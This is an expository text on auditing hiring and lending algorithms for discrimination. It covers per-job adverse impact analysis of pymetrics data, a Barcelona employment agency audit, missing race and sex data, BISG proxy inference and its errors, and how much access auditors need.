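In a guide to fairness testing quoted by Wilson and colleagues, Pymetrics told staff to run the calculation separately for each combination of position and location. But according to Bommasani and colleagues, the company's researchers published selection rates pooled across all applications, regardless of position or employer, and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

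In June 2023, BABL AI audited the same product under New York's law, which allows pooling. Pymetrics ran the tests itself, using data on applications from 2022. The impact ratios were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and the overall verdict was PASS. The calculation left out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and sex.

Two tables in that audit also contradict each other. One lists 197,821 men in total, but the other, which divides the men by race, lists 237,416. A breakdown can't include more men than the total. Someone probably swapped the labels for men and women in the first table, because the totals fit if they are reversed.

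Sarah Bana, a co-author of the 2026 study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the vendor had published "aggregated audits" showing no measurable bias, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value. Her description fits the pooled results but not the Northeastern audit, which never calculated selection rates for real applicants.

### The same vendor, job by job

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Almost all of the applications predate pymetrics' sale to Harver, another seller of hiring software, which announced the purchase in August 2022 (Harver, 2022).

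The researchers first pooled all the positions and, like pymetrics, found every ratio well above 0.8. They then applied their test of size and significance to each position separately. The last two columns of the table use figures corrected for multiple comparisons.

| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
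|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because the positions with adverse impact received unusually many applications. The 82 positions with adverse impact for Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black applicants. There were 47 such positions for Asian applicants, with 115,317 applications. Fortune (2026) correctly reports the figure for Black job seekers as a share of applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, calls it a share of applicants, but the share of applicants is higher, at 30.7%.

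Bommasani and colleagues also calculated that if Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320.

Dividing these shortfalls by the number of applications gives an average gap at the affected positions of about 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. In the pooled data, these groups trail White applicants by only 6 and 5 points. The shortfall for Black applicants exceeds the roughly 9,000 recommendations that would have closed the whole pooled gap, so results elsewhere must have offset part of that shortfall. Either Black applicants did better at other positions, or they applied to positions that recommended more people.

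Averaging the ratios by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an average below the threshold, and it had only a handful of positions.

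Differences between men and women were small. Adverse impact appeared against women in 17 positions and against men in one. Adverse impact was more common when race and sex were considered together, with 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's going to positions with adverse impact against their race-and-sex group. Part of the increase comes from the benchmark, which tends to be higher when there are many small groups.

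Bommasani and colleagues had no access to the development records that might explain why some models fell short of the four-fifths rule. The most likely reason is that pymetrics tested each model on a balanced group of past players, who can be very different from the people who apply for a particular job, a difference that worried the Northeastern auditors. The results also don't show whether the yearly retests caught any of these models, or how quickly pymetrics replaced them.

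### How far the findings reach

The researchers worked under a data agreement much like Northeastern's contract, but with no fee. Pymetrics could review a draft for thirty days, remove confidential information, and ask them to mention any repairs it had begun. It could not veto or alter the findings. The researchers therefore had much more independence than most commercial auditors, which makes the study the strongest evidence available about how one vendor's models treated real applicants.

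The study covers only one vendor, whose games may work quite differently from software that reads résumés. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers did not try to guess it for the rest. The missing data, like the minimum of 30 applicants per position, probably led the study to undercount adverse impact, although people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

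The researchers had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't say whether the models picked good employees or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They have therefore shown adverse impact but not illegal discrimination. American law would not apply to many of the positions. Among applicants who gave a country of residence, about a third lived in the United States, and the most common city was London.

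The records also do not show whom the employers hired. Bommasani and colleagues treat a "do not recommend" as a rejection. This is reasonable given an average of 2,404 applications per position, but some clients divided the scores into more than two categories, and a recruiter could always have overruled the model's recommendation.

Combining records from many employers can, however, show whether the same people are rejected everywhere, provided that the records identify each applicant. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, which is close to the average, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 20 (4%) were rejected for all ten. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against someone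 at several companies.

To see whether these people were unsuited to the work, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. All 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, applicants would have needed to try about 25 of the models that people with similar applications had faced. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough. Neither an audit of one job at a time nor a pooled table of selection rates could have shown that the decisions were not independent.

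### An employment agency in Barcelona

Splitting the data can matter at a single organisation too. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas and did the audit as part of FINDHR, an EU-funded research project. The agency's staff search TalentClue, a commercial platform, for suitable candidates, review the profiles it returns, and send a shortlist to the employer. The data consist of about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

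Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. The shortlisting rates varied with the kind of vacancy:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
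| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gaps also differed in direction between sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were already the majority, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall rates would have found the system fair. This is true of the hiring figures, but her comparison is looser than the one in the pymetrics study, because it compares equal hiring rates with unequal shortlisting rates. The shortlisting rates were unequal even without a breakdown by salary or hours. Women did worse than men in every age group, and in 2017 the overall gap was about 6.5 percentage points. The hiring figures are also the weaker part of the data, since the agency does not systematically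 find out what happens after it sends a shortlist. An auditor who checked the overall shortlisting rates would have noticed a difference, although the ratio of women's rate to men's was perhaps not below four-fifths.

Pooling several years can also hide a disparity. By 2022 the gap in shortlisting had shrunk to less than 1.3 points, while the overall rate had fallen from about 18% to 9%. These figures imply an impact ratio of very roughly 0.7 in 2017 and a little under 0.9 in 2022, so a single average for the five years would not describe either year accurately.

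The audit can't establish who or what caused the gaps. TalentClue's ranking method is secret, the agency's staff kept no record of their search terms, and the data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. Sex is missing from 24% of the records. Galdón-Clavell therefore treats the results as signs of risk and blames neither the software nor the staff.

### Small samples and chance findings

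A serious objection to splitting the results is that it produces small groups and many comparisons. If a vendor has hundreds of positions, a few will appear discriminatory just by chance.

However, chance can't explain most of the pymetrics findings. There were nearly as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, so chance should have produced a similar number of false alarms for both groups. Before correction for multiple comparisons, adverse impact appeared in 46 positions for Hispanic applicants and 136 for Black applicants. Even if all 46 were false alarms, and 46 of the 136 were too, 90 would remain. The correction leaves a similar number, 82.

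The affected positions received an average of nearly 490 applications each from Black applicants, and a 29-point gap in a group of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. In this study, small samples probably hid more disparities than they created, since 974 of the 1,746 positions had too little data to draw any conclusion about Black applicants.

The objection is stronger in Barcelona. The agency's data include only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, of which about 10 led to a shortlisting, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. Galdón-Clavell finds this difference statistically significant but calls it only indicative, and even that may overstate the evidence, because the same person can account for several entries. She also reports that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. But it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates, and at that rate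 285 entries would have led to just one or two, so the absence of any is almost no evidence of a disparity.

An auditor who splits the results by salary, hours, sector, age, education and nationality will find a gap somewhere, and may be able to choose boundaries that make it look larger. In Barcelona the ratios for the two higher salary bands were 0.79 and 0.83, so a slightly different boundary might have changed which of them fell below four-fifths. Grouping by position is safer because the employer defines the position before anyone has seen the results, and because applicants compete with others for the same position.

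When jobs have too few applicants to test separately, an auditor can add up the gaps within each job instead of pooling the applicants. For each job, the auditor calculates how many members of a group would have passed at that job's overall rate, and subtracts this from the number who did. The sum of these differences shows whether the group did worse than expected across all the jobs. This method removes the false disparity that arises when men and women apply for different jobs. But opposite gaps still cancel out, as in jobs X and Y, where the number of women who passed is 20 below expected in one and 20 above in the other. Jobs with more applicants therefore need their own tests as well.

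Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact separately for each position. A vendor with hundreds of clients could publish the results without naming any of them. Alongside the pooled ratio, it could report how many positions were large enough to test and how many of those had adverse impact.

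## When race and gender are not recorded

Testing each job separately works only if the auditor knows the race and sex of enough applicants, and often nobody has recorded this information. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the published New York audits lacked it for some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. BABL AI passed Eightfold's model in 2023 and 2024, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of the people the model had scored.

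### Why the records are missing

American employers often ask applicants for their race and sex, but answering is usually voluntary, and most people in the pymetrics data did not state their race. Some people fear that the answer will count against them. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives this fear and the cost of collecting the data as reasons why American health plans don't know the race of most of their members.

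American law has long barred most lenders from asking applicants their race or sex, to stop lenders from using either in their decisions. Home mortgages are the main exception. Lenders may ask applicants to volunteer this information so they can check their own compliance, but an auditor of car loans or credit cards usually starts with no data on race or sex.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats racial and ethnic origin as sensitive data, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. Sex is not classed as sensitive, so comparing men and women is much easier than comparing ethnic groups. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But one condition is that no other party may access the data,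 which makes it hard for outside auditors to use this exception. The limits on sensitive data also apply to guesses about people's ethnicity, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information counts as sensitive if it indirectly reveals a protected characteristic.

### Leaving out the unknown cases

New York's auditors generally drop applicants of unknown race or sex from the calculation and report how many there were. Dropping them doesn't distort the comparison between groups as long as, within each group, people who withhold the information pass at the same rate as those who give it, even if one group withholds it more often than another.

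An audit that excludes applicants who withhold their race is misleading when withholding is linked to the outcome. Suppose 200 White applicants all state their race and 100 of them pass. Of 200 Black applicants, 100 state their race and 50 of those pass, but only 20 of the 100 who withhold it pass. Both groups appear to pass at 50%, so the published impact ratio is 1.00. The true rate for Black applicants is 70 out of 200, or 35%, so the true ratio is 0.70.

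Something like this could happen if an employer asks about race only at the interview, because the race records would then omit most of the people the tool rejected. A simple check is to calculate the pass rate of applicants with missing data as well. In the example it is 20%, compared with 50% for everyone else, a gap that should prompt an auditor to investigate. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this calculation, but New York does not require it.

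### Bounds on the true ratio

Another option is to work out how far the missing answers could change the result. For each group, Gerchick and colleagues assume that every unknown applicant might belong to it, and that the tool might have selected all of them or none. If a tool assessed n known members of the group and selected s of them, and x applicants are unknown, then:

s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

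Suppose the tool selected 50 of a group's 100 known members, and another 50 people have no recorded race or gender. If all 50 belong to the group, its selection rate is between 33% (50 ÷ 150), if none of them were selected, and 67% (100 ÷ 150), if all were. If the benchmark, the group with the highest recorded rate, has a rate of 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.67 and 1.33. At the upper end, the first group would become the benchmark, and the former benchmark would have a ratio of 0.75.

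Gerchick and colleagues did this for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. For very small groups, such as Pacific Islanders, even a few unknown applicants meant the ratio could be almost anything.

The 70% figure counts worst cases that can't all be true together, because it assigns the same unknown people to each group in turn. It therefore doesn't estimate how many tools fall short. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up 40% of the known applicants, it would get 20 of the 50 unknown people, and its ratio would be between 0.83 and 1.17. Under this assumption, the share of ratios with a lower bound below 0.8 falls to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that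 the assumption holds in practice, because research on how employers collect data on race and sex suggests that people who withhold it differ from those who don't.

An auditor with the tool's records knows how many of the unknown applicants passed, and can narrow the bounds without any such assumption. Suppose 25 of the 50 passed. In the worst case for the group, all 25 who failed belong to it and none of those who passed do, so its rate is 50 ÷ 125, or 40%. In the best case, it is 75 ÷ 125, or 60%. Against the same 50% benchmark, the ratio is now between 0.8 and 1.2. The range would be wider if some of the unknown applicants belonged to the benchmark group, whose rate Gerchick and colleagues also hold fixed.

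### Estimating race from names and addresses

Bounds are useless when nobody's race is known, as with most car loans, because every group's rate could be anything. Auditors then turn to proxy inference, which means estimating race or sex from other information. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues developed using health plan records and published in 2009. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, adopted it to look for discrimination in lending. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains the procedure:

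1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of about 152,000 surnames, which gives the racial breakdown of the people who have each one.
2. Match the address to a small census area, and find what share of each racial group's national population lives there.
3. For each group, multiply the two figures.
4. Divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

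In symbols, for race r, surname s and area g:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum runs over all six racial groups in the census list. The bureau's own example is a person named Smith who lives in California, with the whole state as the area to keep the example simple:

| | People named Smith | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
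|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| Native American | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

Knowing that this Smith lives in California makes them less likely to be Black and more than three times as likely to be Hispanic, because a small share of Black Americans and a large share of Hispanic Americans live there.

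The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname and place of residence are unrelated. The CFPB points out that this assumption would fail if Black people named Jones were especially likely to live in a certain neighbourhood. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a remedy by Greengard and Gelman, who use state voter files to count how often each surname and place occur together.

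In 2018, Ioan Voicu, an economist at a federal banking regulator, published a version of BISG that also uses first names. It multiplies each group's product by the share of the group's members who have the applicant's first name. If the Smith in the example has a first name that is three times as common among Black Americans as in every other group, the Black product triples relative to the other groups' products, and the probability of being Black rises from 17% to 37%.

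The CFPB estimates sex from first names alone, using the Social Security Administration's records of baby names. If 95% of the babies given a certain name were girls, it assigns an applicant with that name a 95% probability of being female. This works poorly for names that both sexes use and for foreign names that are rare in American records, and it can't identify non-binary people.

### How accurate the estimates are

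The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, because mortgage applicants do report their race. It dropped 12% of the sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the census list, which left 190,435 applications. An auditor can add up the probabilities to estimate a group's size, or can assign each person to a group if their probability meets a threshold, such as 80%. The table compares the two approaches using the bureau's counts.

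| | Applicants who reported this race | Estimate from adding up probabilities | Share of the group correctly labelled at 80% | Share of the labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 | 88% | 3% |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 | 39% | 11% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 | 65% | 13% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 | 73% | 15% |
| Multiracial | 741 | 2,612 | 0% | 100% |
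| Native American | 248 | 431 | 0.4% | 83% |

The 80% threshold misses six in ten Black applicants, largely because many Black and White Americans share surnames, so the method has to rely mostly on addresses to tell them apart. The method is nearly useless for Native American and multiracial applicants. It labelled only three people multiracial, all of them wrongly. The probabilities also overestimate the number of applicants in every minority group. The CFPB attributes this to using figures for the whole population, when mortgage applicants are more often White. The same error could occur with any lender or employer whose applicants differ in racial makeup from their neighbours.

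### How errors change the measured gap

An auditor could tolerate many wrong labels if the errors cancelled out, but they often don't. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows why, using an invented town with two neighbourhoods. In the richer one, 70 loan applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poorer one, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only where people live, so applying a threshold labels everyone in the richer area A and everyone in the poorer area B.

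The alternative is to weight each applicant by probability. Each applicant in the richer area counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B. A group's approval rate is the sum of its weights among approved applicants divided by the sum of its weights among all applicants. The first and third lenders below come from Chen and colleagues, and the second is a variation on them. All gaps are in percentage points in favour of group A.

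| | Approved in richer area (A, B) | Approved in poorer area (A, B) | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 treats neighbours equally | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender 2 favours A over B | 80%, 60% | 40%, 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |
| Lender 3 favours B over A | 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |

Labels overstate the gap in all three cases because they count the successful B applicants in the richer area as A and the unsuccessful A applicants in the poorer area as B. Weights give the right answer only for the first lender. They assume that neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race, so they miss much of the gap when a lender prefers A applicants to their B neighbours. This is a serious weakness because the auditor may be looking for that unequal treatment.

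Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications, using only the census area to estimate race. Labels generally overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weights understated them. Higher thresholds increased the overstatement, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% also increased the share of people without a label from 6.5% to 63%. Lower thresholds did better only because two errors partly offset each other, so Chen and colleagues advise against relying on low thresholds.

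The CFPB, which uses weights, warned in 2014 that thresholds could shrink the measured gaps. This can happen when labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, because they mix the two groups and make their results look more alike. But where wealth, race and address are closely linked, as in American lending, thresholds are more likely to exaggerate the gaps.

These errors became the subject of a public dispute after Ally, a large car lender, agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million to settle charges supported partly by BISG estimates. Ally denied any measurable discrimination. F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers, reported on an industry-commissioned study that tested BISG on mortgages and found that it inflated the gap in interest paid by Black borrowers by 87%. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) recounts that the researchers who ran that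 study had tried and failed to reproduce the CFPB's measure from its published code. The industry had an obvious interest in this result, but internal documents show CFPB officials also acknowledging that the method might overestimate disparities, according to F&I and Showroom's *(UPDATED) CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015).

### What proxies can't settle

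Kallus and colleagues prove that an auditor generally can't determine the size of a disparity from names and addresses, even with unlimited data. The auditor has one dataset with addresses and decisions, and another, such as the census, with addresses and races. Neither links race to decisions, and many different combinations of race and decision would fit both datasets.

Instead of a single estimate, they calculate the full range of disparities that the data allow. If a share b of the applicants in an area belong to group B, and the lender approves a share y of all applicants there, then the share who are both in B and approved must be:

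- at least b + y − 1, or zero if that is negative
- at most b or y, whichever is smaller

The auditor knows that the second lender in the table approved 74 of the 100 applicants in the richer area, and that 30 of those applicants belong to group B. At least 4 of the 30 must have been approved, because the lender rejected only 26 people, and all 30 could have been. In the poorer area, the lender approved 26 people, and anywhere from none to all of them could belong to B. Overall, it approved between 4 and 56 of the 100 B applicants, and the rest of its 100 approvals went to A. The true gap is 36 points in favour of A, but the auditor can only establish that it lies between 92 points in favour of A and 12 points in favour of B. For the first lender, the auditor can work out that the gap is exactly 40 points, because the address predicts the decision perfectly.

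Kallus and colleagues tried this on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range was wide and included zero, so they could not tell which group was at a disadvantage. Public mortgage data contain no surnames, so the test did not include BISG, which would presumably have given narrower ranges.

Strong proxies can give a clear answer. In the same paper, the researchers studied an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. As proxies, they used genetic variants closely linked to both race and the right dose. The ranges showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to patients who needed one if they were Asian, but not whether Black or White patients did better.

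Unlike a loan officer, an algorithm always gives applicants with identical inputs the same decision. Chen and colleagues note that the weighted method is therefore accurate if the proxies include all the information that the algorithm uses. But the census doesn't report race by credit score or work history, so the auditor would still need a sample of similar applicants whose race is known.

### Who accepts inferred race

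Proxy inference is well established in American lending. The federal banking regulators' examination procedures allow surnames to stand in for ethnicity and first names for sex. The CFPB never required lenders to use BISG, but RATA Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), a vendor's guide, says the bureau's paper made it the de facto standard. Changes to federal lending rules in 2026 may reduce demand for proxy-based tests. Health insurers and researchers have also used BISG widely, and in 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator proposed that life insurers test their underwriting with the version that includes first names.

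*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guidance from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explicitly prohibits hiring audits in the city from using inferred race or sex. An employer without enough demographic data can use records from other employers or "test data", for which the department has set no requirements.

At least one published audit used inferred data despite guidance that rules it out for any bias audit. HackerRank sells employers coding tests and a tool that flags suspected cheating. *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (Brown, 2024) reports BABL AI's audit of that tool. HackerRank had no self-reported data, so it used open-source software to guess race and gender from names. The summary says the results are likely to count as test data, which is a generous reading of the guidance, but leaves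 the decision to the city.

The software could not assign a race to 1,053 applicants, and the audit left them out. Among the rest, 14% of applicants labeled Hispanic and 24% of those labeled Black were flagged. The impact ratios are still above 0.8 because they compare the shares of applicants who were not flagged. One of the audit's criteria requires HackerRank to carry errors in the inferred labels through to the impact ratios. BABL AI marked this criterion as passed, but the published tables give no margin of error. The tables also list 807 Black men and 807 Black women, while the table for race alone lists only 1,070 Black applicants.

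### Keeping the labels away from the company

People might be more willing to state their race if the company judging them never saw the answer. A trusted intermediary, such as a university or a civil rights group, could collect the answers, receive the decisions from the company, and send back only the totals for each group. The intermediary would not need to know how the algorithm works.

With secure computation, no single organisation has to be trusted with the answers. In a simple version, each person's device records their answer as 1 if they belong to a group and 0 if they don't, then splits it into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. Three people with the answers 1, 0 and 1 might send 57, 12 and −30 to one organisation and −56, −12 and 31 to another. Neither organisation can tell from its own numbers who belongs to the group. If the company approves all three people, the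 first organisation reports a total of 39 and the second reports −37, which add up to 2, the number of approved applicants in the group. The two organisations must not share their individual numbers, and they must refuse requests about very short lists, because a total for one person would reveal that person's answer.

Chen and colleagues said that auditors have to guess partly because such systems are lacking. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, which began in the United States in 2020, keeps race labels separate from users' accounts. Airbnb sends guests' profile photos and first names to an outside firm, which records the race that a viewer would probably perceive. Airbnb then analyses the labels in a dataset designed to prevent anyone from linking them to an account. In 2021, 94.1% of booking attempts by guests perceived as White succeeded, compared with 91.4% for guests perceived as Black. The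 scheme protects guests' privacy, but it is not an independent audit because Airbnb does the analysis itself. It also relies on human guesses about race.

### The objection to guessing

Many people object to guessing someone's race at all. Guessing assumes that race can be inferred from a name or address, and the result may contradict how people see themselves. It also overrides the choice of anyone who declined to answer. The errors are worst for Native American and multiracial people, whom audits already tend to leave out. A company could also use a file of probable races to discriminate.

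The usual reply, which Gerchick and colleagues quote from Miranda Bogen and her co-authors, is that "organizations cannot address demographic disparities that they cannot see." This is most persuasive in lending, where a ban on guessing would leave auditors with almost nothing to compare. It is weaker in hiring, where employers can ask applicants for their race and gender, and auditors can at least use bounds to show how much the missing answers matter. Perceived race can also be more relevant than actual race when auditors are looking for bias by people who see only a name or a photo, as Airbnb's hosts do.

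Much of the objection is to labelling individuals, which auditors can often avoid. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes estimating only the make-up of groups. Suppose an employer accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants, and a statistical model estimates that women make up 35% of those accepted and 45% of those rejected. That is 140 women accepted and 270 rejected, a selection rate of 34%, compared with 44% for men. The auditor gets an impact ratio of 0.77 without deciding whether any one applicant is a woman. The model still has to learn from people whose sex is known, so some applicants have to be asked.

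## What each level of access lets an auditor find

An auditor who knows applicants' race and sex can measure a disparity. To find its cause or learn whether the company could avoid it, the auditor also needs access to the tool. That access ranges from a table of totals to the code. In the table below, features are the pieces of information a model uses, and weights are the numbers it learns in training.

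| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can work out | What the auditor takes on trust | Bias that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary table from the client | Impact ratios, significance, whether the totals agree | The counts, exclusions and group labels | Disparities in single jobs or among people left out |
| Individual outcomes with group labels | Ratios for each job, year or combination of groups | That the records are complete | The cause of any disparity |
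| The ability to submit inputs | How changing an application changes the result | That applicants face the same version of the tool | Anything the auditor doesn't think to test |
| Scores, features and training data | Which features go with the disparity, and what the model learned from | That the company trained the model as it describes | Whether another model would do the job as well with less disparity |
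| Code, weights and the ability to retrain | How other versions of the model would perform | That the company's measure of a good employee or borrower is sound | Bias in that measure, and in what people do after the tool has run |

Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores résumés and passes anyone with at least 60 points. The tool takes points off for a gap in employment, which more women than men have. A thousand men and a thousand women apply for one job:

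| | Men who pass | Women who pass |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 450 of 900 | 300 of 600 |
| Gap | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
| All | 460 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 |

A summary table like PwC's would contain only the bottom row. In that row, women have an impact ratio of 0.74, with a z of about 5.5, so the auditor can see the disparity. But if the client had pooled this job with others, the auditor might have missed it.

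With individual outcomes, the auditor can recalculate the ratio and check each job separately, as Bommasani and colleagues did with pymetrics' records. But a list of who passed, by sex, still contains no information about gaps.

An auditor who can submit inputs can look for the cause of a disparity by entering the same résumé twice, once with a two-year gap. If the score drops from 65 to 50 with the gap, the tool is penalizing it. But the auditor has to think of testing for gaps, and without records of real applicants, can't tell how many have one or how the penalty affects women.

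With scores and features, an auditor can fill in the other two rows of the table. Among applicants without a gap, men and women both pass at a rate of 50%, and among those with one, both pass at 10%, so the gap accounts for the whole disparity. The training data may also show where the penalty came from. If the model was trained on recruiters' past decisions, it may have reproduced their bias against gaps.

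Finding a remedy takes the most access. Deleting the gap feature may not be enough, because a model can often infer a gap from the dates of someone's jobs. The auditor has to retrain the model without the feature, then measure its accuracy and the impact ratio again. If the new model picks good employees about as well and women's ratio rises to 0.95, the employer has an alternative. The Northeastern auditors could have tried this on only one of the seven pymetrics models.

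An employer that buys its tool from a vendor often can't offer this much. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another firm's model usually has the logs and the instructions given to the model, but not its weights or training data. The New York auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting even the data for an impact ratio from employers or vendors.

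### The argument over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms computer scientists use for levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how developers built and use the system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) still uses most of these terms.

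Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits have several weaknesses. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. In the résumé example, they couldn't tell whether the scoring model penalises gaps or the software that reads the résumés gets the dates wrong. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even when its underlying reasoning is biased, and black-box methods of explaining a decision are often unreliable.

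Much of this argument concerns chatbots and similar systems, where an auditor may be looking for a rare but dangerous output. A disparity in pass rates is much easier to find from outside because it affects many people at once. The point about separate parts applies fully to hiring tools.

Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA replied within weeks in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog, mathbabe. She uses all the historical data she can get, so she can see how a system treated real people without guessing at inputs. She thinks an auditor should decide whether something is going wrong, and the people who will fix it should find out where. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. She doesn't care how an algorithm produces its results as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

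Casper and colleagues use "black box" for an audit in which the auditor sends queries to the system, while O'Neil uses it for one in which the auditor has records of real decisions. Those records are better evidence of a disparity than any set of invented inputs, and O'Neil is right that an auditor can find a disparity without the model's weights. But under her division of labour, nobody outside the company would check whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, and an auditor can't determine that from outcomes alone.

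*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the middle position that black-box access is the least an auditor should have. Queries give direct evidence about the system under audit, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor test cases that haven't come up yet. Algorithms are better suited to this testing than human recruiters, because an auditor can query them repeatedly and they will treat real applicants the same way as test cases. That consistency depends on the company's good faith, since a company that controls what the auditor sees can make a system look fairer than it is.

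Auditors may not have much choice about how much access they get. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making AI companies more secretive about their data and model designs, which makes black-box methods more attractive. Some developers publish their models' weights, but a vendor that builds a hiring tool on one of those models can still keep its own training data and instructions secret.

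### Query budgets

A vendor that lets an auditor submit inputs may limit the number or charge for each one. Checking one résumé with and without a gap takes two queries. Checking whether any penalty for the gap depends on the job, the length of the gap and the applicant's experience takes many more. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations, and a tool that analyzes free text or video interviews has far more possible inputs.

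A limit on queries reduces precision most for small groups. Suppose an auditor may submit 2,000 real applications and draws them at random from a pool that is 60% White and 1% Native American. About 1,200 will come from White applicants, enough to estimate a pass rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points. Only about 20 will come from Native American applicants, which gives a margin of 22 points. To get 200 Native American applicants and reduce the margin to 7 points, the auditor would need 20,000 queries.

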